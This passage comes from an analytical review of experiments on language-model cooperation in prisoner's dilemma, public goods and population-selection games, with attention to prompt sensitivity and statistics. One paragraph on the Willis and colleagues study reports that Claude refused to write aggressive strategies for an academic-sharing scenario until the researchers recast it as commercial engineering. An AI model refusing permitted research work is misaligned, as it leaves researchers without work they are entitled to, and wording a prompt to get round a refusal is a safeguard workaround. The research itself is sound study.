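Which format produces the least cooperation depends on the opponent. With the table, GPT-5.2 defected against ALLC even in the first round, before seeing any of its moves. Against a copy, it cooperated 97% of the time overall, so it must have cooperated in at least 70% of first rounds. Feedback can't explain a difference in the opening move, but the prompts could. The opponent "follows a fixed external policy" in the prompt for ALLC and is a model "with the same prompt framing" in the prompt for copies. A model might reasonably try to exploit the first opponent and expect the second to choose as it does. Comparing copies with fixed opponents therefore mixes the effect of feedback with the effect of this wording. Researchers could separate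 them by describing the opponent the same way in both prompts.

### One added sentence

Pal and colleagues tested a more obvious kind of change by adding a sentence about the model's goal to their neutral prompt. They again asked for a move after each possible outcome, 50 times each. The table shows the reference strategy closest to each model's answers for six of the nine sentences they tried:

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
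|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Try to get more points than the other agent" | ALLD | ALLD | ALLD | ALLD | Grim trigger |
| An instruction to exploit the other agent fully | ALLD | ALLD | ALLD | ALLD | ALLD |
| An instruction to earn as many points as it can | ALLD | ALLD | ALLD | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger |
| "Think about winning" | ALLD | ALLD | ALLD | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger |
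| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" | ALLC | Forgiver | ALLC | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Be a saint" | ALLC | ALLC | ALLC | ALLC | Forgiver |

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5 points and switches otherwise. GPT-5 followed it only loosely.

The first sentence made four of the five models defect unconditionally. Two copies of any of these four would have a mutual cooperation rate of 0% with the sentence and a high rate without it.

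This sensitivity differs from the kind Ye and colleagues found. ALLD is a sensible response to the first sentence because it never finishes behind its opponent. The models did what the researchers asked, and Pal and colleagues describe the shifts as predictable. A model that ignored a change of goal would be less useful.

Some published experiments, such as *CoopEval*, tell the model to maximise its points, and others, such as Pal and colleagues' main experiment, do not. When cooperation rates from these studies differ, part of the difference may come from this instruction.

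A vague instruction can also change how a model plays. The instruction "Play like a pro" moved Claude from Forgiver to win-stay, lose-shift and Llama to grim trigger, while the other three models hardly changed. The mutual cooperation rate in self-play would not show these changes, because two copies of a model using any of these strategies cooperate throughout.

### Dilemmas with a moral side

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) sets the game in stories where defecting is plainly wrong. In one, the heads of two AI companies decide each month whether to train their models on private data. If only one does, it wins 75% of the new users. If both do, the press finds out and the number of new users falls to 60. The other stories are about whether to honour a contract to report earnings truthfully and whether to sell an environmentally harmful cleaning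 product as safe. A neutral version served as the baseline.

The opponent either always cooperated or always defected, and in half the conditions a player whose income fell too low went out of business. The published averages combine the prisoner's dilemma with a public goods game. Averaging the printed results for the prisoner's dilemma alone gives a different picture:

| Model | Both games, neutral | Both games, moral | Prisoner's dilemma, neutral | Prisoner's dilemma, moral |
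|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 76% | 34% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% | 8% | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% | 21% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 49% | 16% | 24% |
| o3-mini | 20% | 47% | 33% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 30% | 2% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 23% | 9% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Every model's combined average cooperation rate was higher in the moral stories. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, the increase was large only for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and o3-mini's rate fell by half.

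Like Pal and colleagues' sentences, these stories give a model a reason to respond, because cooperating now means keeping a contract or protecting users. A higher rate therefore shows that a rate from an abstract game may not apply to a business decision, but not that the model is fragile. The relationship between the players also matters. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that presenting a game as sharing between friends, instead of as business, raises cooperation by 31 points on average. That estimate covers three models and four games, and comes from reconstructed published rates rather than a new experiment.

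Pal and colleagues describe an earlier study by Huynh and colleagues in which models' strategies depended strongly on whether the prompt was in English or Vietnamese, and also on the size of the payoffs. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) examines the same two factors.

### The case for a trait

Those who see cooperation as a trait can point out that models differ widely even when the prompt is the same. Affonso randomised the letters for the moves and used one prompt structure throughout (the rules, the history, then the request for a move). The 25 models' cooperation rates still ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, so neither the letters nor the prompt can account for the whole range.

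Some behaviour also stays the same when the prompt is reworded. According to Pal and colleagues' review, GPT-4 kept playing like grim trigger when Akata and colleagues renamed the moves or replaced points with dollars or coins. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, several small models still cooperated more than people when the moves were called blue and yellow.

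Backmann and colleagues' results support this view more strongly than their averages do. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the three highest cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma in each of the three moral stories, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were always in the bottom three. The rank correlation between the models' cooperation rates in the neutral and moral versions of the game is 0.77, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Most of the difference in order comes from GPT-4o, which rose from sixth place in the neutral version to second in the moral ones, and o3-mini, which fell from second to fifth.

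Backmann and colleagues also had GPT-4o paraphrase two of the prompts three times each, and the cooperation rates of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 changed by only 1.8 points on average. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the four original rates were at or near 0% or 100% and so could move in only one direction. Both models cooperated 100% of the time in a public goods game, and DeepSeek-R1 cooperated less than 2% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma. Only GPT-4o's rate in the prisoner's dilemma, 75%, could have risen or fallen by more than a couple of points.

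Giving every model the same prompt makes the comparison between them fair, but it doesn't show that the result would hold with another prompt. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 lost 75 points between the prose and the list, while DeepSeek lost 1. The gap between the two models changed by 74 points, more than the range across Affonso's 25 models. Randomising the letters would not have prevented this, because they are only one part of the prompt.

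### How much 300 decisions are worth

Thirty matches of ten rounds give 300 decisions for each player. As in the Flood-Dresher series, decisions in the same match are not independent, so they provide less evidence than 300 independent decisions would.

The within-match correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike two decisions from the same match are than two from different matches. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if every decision in a match is the same. For matches of m rounds, the number of independent decisions that would carry the same information is:

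effective number = total decisions ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With ten rounds per match and a correlation of 0.9 between decisions in the same match, 300 decisions carry about as much information as 33 independent ones (300 ÷ 9.1). At a cooperation rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is then about 17 percentage points either way, compared with 6 for 300 independent decisions. Lengthening the matches to 100 rounds barely reduces this margin, because at the same correlation 3,000 decisions still carry only about as much information as 33 independent ones.

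Correlations this high are realistic. Ye and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 62.0 to 88.3 points for the fall in GPT-5.2's cooperation rate from the prose to the list. The width of the interval implies that the cooperation rate with the list had a standard deviation of about 35 points across matches. The standard deviation would be about 9 points if decisions were independent, and 42 if both players in each match either always cooperated or never did. The correlation between decisions in the same match was therefore roughly 0.7, and the average cooperation rate of 23.0% combines a few highly cooperative matches with many that had almost no cooperation.

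Ye and colleagues treat each match as one observation, which gives an interval of about 13 points either side. Treating each decision as independent would have wrongly narrowed that to between 3 and 4 points. The fall of 75 points would be convincing with either interval, but a difference of 10 points would be convincing only with the narrower one.

In Backmann and colleagues' results, o3-mini cooperated 60.0% of the time against ALLC in the neutral prisoner's dilemma, with a standard deviation of 54.8 points over five matches. Three matches of full cooperation and two of none would give exactly those figures, so there may have been no match with a rate near 60%. Three out of five is compatible with a true share of fully cooperative matches anywhere between 15% and 95%, so the apparent drop in o3-mini's cooperation in the moral stories could easily be due to chance.

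Because the opponent always cooperated (ALLC), every round was CC in the three cooperative matches and DC in the other two. If two copies of the agent played each other, the same average cooperation rate could come from a mixture of all-CC and all-DD matches, like the one described earlier.

### Rankings across many prompts

More matches make the rate for one prompt more precise, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from choosing that prompt. If researchers use k prompts drawn from the range they care about, the uncertainty in a model's average rate is roughly:

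(standard error)² = (spread between prompts)² ÷ k + (spread between matches)² ÷ total matches

Suppose rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between prompts and 35 points between matches with the same prompt. Thirty matches with one prompt then estimate the average rate across prompts with a standard error of 21 points. Dividing the thirty matches equally among ten prompts reduces the standard error to 9 points.

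Researchers would have to run every model with every prompt and compare the rankings to settle whether the rate is a trait of the model. If a new prompt raises or lowers all the models' rates by similar amounts, the ranking stays the same, and it makes sense to call one model more cooperative than another. A rate describes only the combination of model and prompt if the ranking changes with the prompt. Backmann and colleagues' results with three moral stories look more like the first case, and Ye and colleagues' results with different persona formats look more like the second.

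A useful set of prompts would vary the layout, wording, move names and language while keeping the goal the same, and would then repeat everything with a different goal. The opponents would have to stay the same throughout. Ye and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how large a change would overturn a claim, and testing several model families before making claims about language models in general. They accept that every empirical method is sensitive to how researchers apply it, but reply that other fields have routine checks for this that simulations with language models lack.

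## From copies of one model to mixed populations

When two copies of a model play each other, a change of prompt affects both players. In practice, a company's agent will often meet agents that have different instructions or run on a different model. We can't predict the results of those matches from self-play unless we also know how each agent treats the others.

### From pairings to a population

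To calculate a population's cooperation rate, we need a table of how often each type of agent cooperates with every type, including its own. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), who also tested the four Chinese models described earlier, gives such tables for four other models. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which played each other as computer programs in matches of 1,000 rounds.

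Suppose a share a of the population is aggressive, the rest is cooperative, and partners meet at random. Let p with two letters be how often the first type cooperates with the second. Then:

population's cooperation rate = a² × p_AA + a(1 − a) × (p_AC + p_CA) + (1 − a)² × p_CC

Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies never cooperated with each other, while its cooperative strategies cooperated with each other 99.1% of the time. In mixed pairs, the aggressive side cooperated 29.7% of the time and the cooperative side 29.8%. In a population split evenly between the two types, each of these four rates has a weight of one quarter, so the overall cooperation rate is about 40%. With more types, the overall rate is still the sum of the table's entries, each multiplied by the share of the type making the move and the share of its partner's type.

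| Model | Aggressive pairs | Mixed pairs | Cooperative pairs | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 30% | 99% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 9% | 100% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 63% | 100% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1% | 3% | 100% | 26% |

The cooperative strategies of all four models look the same when they play each other, but the even mixes differ by about 40 points. The difference comes from the first two columns, which a test of cooperative agents in self-play would leave out. For Claude, averaging the two self-play rates gives 50%, 10 points above the even mix's rate, because the cooperative strategies mostly stop cooperating when they meet an aggressive one.

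Claude's mixed pairs also had almost no mutual cooperation, despite a cooperation rate of 30%. They averaged 1.89 points a round, which implies a mutual cooperation rate (CC) of about 0.1% under the payoff formula given earlier. Exactly one player cooperated in 59% of rounds. This resembles play between two tit-for-tat players after a single defection, when they take turns defecting. The even mix as a whole therefore has a CC rate of about 25% and a mutual defection rate (DD) of about 45%.

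Filling in the table takes many more matches than self-play does. The 25 models that Affonso compared form 25 pairings of a model with its own copy and 300 pairings of two different models.

### Strategies under selection

The mix of agents in a population also changes, because people tend to drop agents that do badly. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) studied this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. They had the models write whole strategies because earlier work found that models asked for one move at a time miss simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves. People can also inspect a written strategy before using it.

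The models wrote their strategies under three kinds of prompt. The default prompt described the game directly. With the "refine" prompt, the model then criticised its strategy and rewrote it. The "prose" prompt presented the game as a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation. The researchers dropped one situation, about sharing findings with a fellow academic, because Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it. It stopped refusing once they changed the setting to commercial engineering.

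To simulate selection, they used a Moran process, a standard model of evolution in a small population. It starts with 12 agents, each labelled aggressive, cooperative or neutral, and repeats these steps:

1. Every agent plays a match against every other agent, using a strategy drawn at random from those written for its label.
2. The program adds up each agent's points.
3. It picks one agent to copy, with a probability proportional to those points.
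4. The copy replaces an agent picked at random.

The process ends when all 12 agents have the same label. If the labels made no difference to the score, each label's chance of taking over would equal its starting share.

In the first selection step with Claude Sonnet 4.6's default strategies, there are four agents of each label. An aggressive agent averages about 1.6 points a round over its 11 matches, and the others average about 2.6. The agent to be copied therefore has a 24% chance of being aggressive, instead of 33%. The number of aggressive agents has a 25% chance of falling and a 16% chance of rising. This difference is small in one step, but aggressive agents took over in only 2% of repeated runs.

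Zúñiga Bolívar ran the process 500 times per condition, compared with 100 in the original study. Some runs started with four agents of each label, and others with eight aggressive agents and two of each of the other labels. In the runs with noise, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. The table gives the share of runs in which aggressive agents took over, averaged over the three kinds of prompt. The first two models are from the study by Willis and colleagues.

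| Model | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected with no advantage | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 22% | 50% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 23% | 42% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 27% | 34% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 32% | 48% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 33% | 53% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6% | 23% | 32% | 59% |

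With equal starting shares and no noise, aggressive agents won less often than their starting share in all twelve combinations of newer model and prompt. Cooperative agents won most often in ten combinations, and neutral agents narrowly led in the other two. Whether cooperative or neutral agents led matters little, because neutral strategies cooperate almost as much as cooperative ones.

Selection can therefore move a population far from its initial cooperation rate. With Claude Sonnet 4.6's default strategies, the rate, averaged over the runs, rises from about 56% to 98% in the equal population and from 23% to 88% when the population starts with an aggressive majority.

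A high initial cooperation rate can help the aggressive agents. With the default prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's strategies cooperated most in mixed pairs, and its aggressive agents took over in 14% of runs, compared with 2% for GPT-5.4 Mini, whose strategies cooperated least. Gemini's aggressive strategies earned 2.4 points a round against its cooperative ones, while GPT's earned 1.1 because its cooperative strategies almost always defected in return.

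The 500 runs make these percentages precise to within a few points, but all of them reuse the same 25 strategies per label. As Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges, this leaves open how much the results would change if the model wrote a new set. Differences in coding skill may also affect the comparison between developers, because each developer's own model turned its strategies into code, whereas GPT-4o did this for both models in the original study.

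The prompt also mattered more than the model in some conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive agents turned a majority into a takeover in 12% of runs with the default prompt and 59% with the refine prompt. This difference is larger than any between the models' averages in that column. The refine prompt, which had the model criticise and rewrite its strategies, made it better at writing aggressive ones.

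### What noise changes

Noise removed most of the disadvantage of being aggressive. Averaged over the four newer models, the rate of aggressive takeovers rose from 13% to 29% when the types started in equal numbers, and from 42% to 65% when aggressive agents started in the majority. Cooperative agents were still the most common winners in seven of the twelve equal-start conditions with noise. With noise and an aggressive majority, aggressive agents were the most common winners in all twelve conditions, and in three of them their win rate exceeded their starting share of the population.

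The payoffs of simple strategies help explain this. Without errors, two tit-for-tat players each earn 3 points a round. When noise reverses a tenth of moves, they keep retaliating for each other's accidents and average only 2.25. The same noise raises the payoff of two ALLD players from 1 point to 1.29, because it turns some of their defections into cooperation. The tit-for-tat pair's advantage therefore falls from 2 points to about 1.

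Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies were especially vulnerable. With the default prompt, two of them playing each other averaged 2.99 points without noise and 2.07 with it. Two ALLC players would still have earned 2.89 under the same noise, so most of the loss came from how the strategies responded to errors. Self-play without noise would not reveal this weakness, because cooperative strategies then have almost no defections to respond to. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise also helps aggressive agents by making retaliation harder to justify, because a defection that ends mutual cooperation could be an accident, whereas without noise it must be deliberate.

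### Groups instead of pairs

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later reached a much less hopeful result in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They had six models write "collective" and "exploitative" strategies for three 20-round games with many players. One was a public goods game, in which each player either keeps 1 point or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players. In another, half the group had to contribute to avoid a shared loss. In the third, players harvested a resource that regrows.

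They simulated 512 users, spread evenly at first over the six models and two kinds of strategy. In each generation, the users' agents played in random groups of 4 or 64. The 64 highest-scoring users kept their strategies. The others copied users in proportion to their payoffs and occasionally switched to a new type at random. The researchers ran this 100 times for each game and group size, and recorded which type had the most users at the end:

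| Game | Groups of 4: leading type | Welfare | Groups of 64: leading type | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Claude Haiku 4.5, exploitative (100% of runs) | 20% | Claude Haiku 4.5, exploitative (100%) | 12% |
| Avoiding a shared loss | Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, exploitative (50% each) | 52% | Claude Haiku 4.5, exploitative (100%) | 20% |
| Shared resource | Gemini 2.5 Flash, collective (91%) | 73% | Claude Haiku 4.5, exploitative (98%) | 5% |

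Welfare here is the players' total payoff on a scale from the worst possible (0%) to the best possible (100%). In groups of four, no type ever reached three-quarters of the users, so none took over. In the public goods game with groups of 64, one type reached that share after 14 generations on average.

The abstract of the February 2026 version states that more recent models tend to produce worse outcomes when agents put their own gain first. The experiments can't separate the effect of a model's age from other differences. The models the paper calls state-of-the-art came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other three were open models from other developers, and two of those were not reasoning models. No developer had both an older and a newer model in the test. In the public goods game, exploitative strategies from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, still produced good welfare, while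 those from Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the worst possible welfare.

The contrast with the prisoner's dilemma probably has more to do with the game. A player in a pair can retaliate against the one opponent who defected, but a player who stops contributing in a public goods game also punishes everyone who contributed. Exploitative players can therefore benefit from cooperators without facing targeted retaliation. Even in groups of four, exploitative strategies led in two of the three games.

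Larger groups hinder cooperation in two ways. A player who contributes 1 point gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Cooperative agents are also less likely to be grouped only with each other. If half the users are collective, about one in sixteen groups of four consists entirely of collective users, and these groups do well and attract imitators, but a group of 64 almost never has that makeup. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether group size or the method of selection explains the difference between the two sets of results.

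Claude Haiku 4.5 also shows why a single label for a model can mislead. It was the only model whose collective strategies achieved the highest possible welfare in the shared-resource game at every group size, but its exploitative strategies were the ones that spread. A self-play test with cooperative instructions would not have detected that spread.

### When partners change

Playing in pairs doesn't always protect cooperation, since a player can retaliate only if it meets the same partner again. *CoopEval* tested this by giving each of its six players a new random partner every round. Players could see what a partner had done in up to three recent rounds, so they could still reward or punish it for that behaviour. In one version, they could also see the records of the partner's earlier partners.

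| Condition | Average payoff | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 1.097 | 10% |
| Same partner throughout | 1.770 | 77% |
| Changing partners, with the partner's record | 1.407 | 41% |
| Changing partners, with earlier partners' records too | 1.358 | 36% |

Cooperation fell by about half when partners changed, even though the players had information that could sustain it. In theory, the additional records should help, because players can use them to tell whether a partner defected against a cooperator or punished a defector. Cooperation was slightly lower with the records, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

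The models' moves suggest that they used reputation poorly. Across the benchmark's four games, they cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record yet. When a partner had defected, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time. Defections made as punishment also go on a player's record and can lead new partners to defect. The researchers note that a few uncooperative players may spoil everyone's interactions in this way.

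Average payoffs with a fixed partner also predicted payoffs with changing partners poorly. With a fixed partner, all six players earned between 1.70 and 1.82 points a round. When partners changed and players could see only their partner's own record, GPT-4o earned 1.58 and Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 1.13.

### When selection raises cooperation

*CoopEval* also simulated users moving to better-performing models. All six players started with equal shares of the population. In each of 1,000 steps, the program multiplied each player's share by e^(0.1 × its average payoff), then rescaled the shares to add up to 1. If one player earns 0.1 points a round more than another, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by about 1% in each step. If the payoff gap stayed constant, that ratio would grow roughly 22,000-fold over the 1,000 steps.

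Selection for higher points raised cooperation from 77% to 98% in repeated play against the same partner, but lowered it from 10% to zero in single rounds. GPT-4o, the most cooperative player in single rounds, earned the fewest points there and lost its share of the population. The researchers did not simulate selection with changing partners, so the result for repeated play may not hold in that setting.

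As one model takes over a population through selection, it mostly meets copies of itself, so the population's cooperation rate approaches that model's self-play rate. But the self-play rate doesn't determine which model takes over, because a model's success before then depends on its payoffs against all the others.

### A few persistent defectors

A population may also contain agents that selection never removes. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) placed five agents, instructed to keep defecting, in a population of 104. All agents in a population ran on the same model and played five rounds with the usual payoffs. For GPT-5.5, the cooperation rate was 95.4% without the defectors and 83.0% with them. For GLM-4.7, the rates were 77.9% and 65.4%.

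Part of this difference is automatic, because the rate includes the defectors' own moves. The ordinary agents may also have stopped cooperating with the defectors, which would be sensible. The population formula can estimate how much of the difference these two effects explain. If every agent is equally likely to meet every other, about 91% of pairs consist of two ordinary agents. If those agents treated each other as before, the rate would still be 86.4% for GPT-5.5 and 70.6% for GLM-4.7, even if nobody cooperated in the other 9% of pairs.

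The reported rates are 3 and 5 percentage points below these minimums, so ordinary agents probably also cooperated less with each other. The evidence is stronger for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its average payoff fell by more than 30%, to 1.538 points, while by the same reasoning the matches involving defectors could explain a drop of only about 5%.

The population formula is limited because it assumes that how one type treats another does not depend on who else is present. Chen and colleagues' agents carried a memory from round to round, so meeting a defector may have changed how they treated others. If so, an estimate based on separate pairings would overstate cooperation. The estimate also assumes that agents meet at random, and the published figures are averages of three runs without margins of error.

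### Copies on different teams

Even copies of one model can form a mixed population if they belong to different groups. Tonini and Galke divided their six players into two teams of three and compared three tournaments. In the first, the players competed individually and each met all the others. In the second, they met only rivals and tried to maximise their team's score. In the third, they met both teammates and rivals and tried to maximise both their team's score and their own.

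| Model | Individual play | Rivals only | Teammates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14b | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14b | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most in the third tournament, mainly because they cooperated more with teammates. Tonini and Galke compare this with a theory of human cooperation, in which repeated contact and rivalry between groups together promote more cooperation than either does alone.

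A simpler explanation is that the second tournament had no matches between teammates. Teammates who are trying to maximize their team's score face no dilemma, because each cooperative move raises the pair's joint total. Without these matches, the tournament's average would be lower even if players treated rivals the same way in both tournaments.

First moves are a better test, because the prompt did not identify the opponent in the first round. Phi4 cooperated in 43% of first moves in the third tournament and 29% in each of the others. Qwen3 cooperated in 39% in the third and 26% to 27% in the others. But two of a player's five opponents in the third tournament were teammates, so there was more reason to cooperate with an unknown opponent than in a tournament with only rivals.

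Cogito was the exception. It cooperated most when it met only rivals and distinguished least between teammates and rivals. It also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game, so the researchers suspected that it understood the setting less well. Its high cooperation rate in individual play was therefore a poor predictor of whether it would favour its own team.
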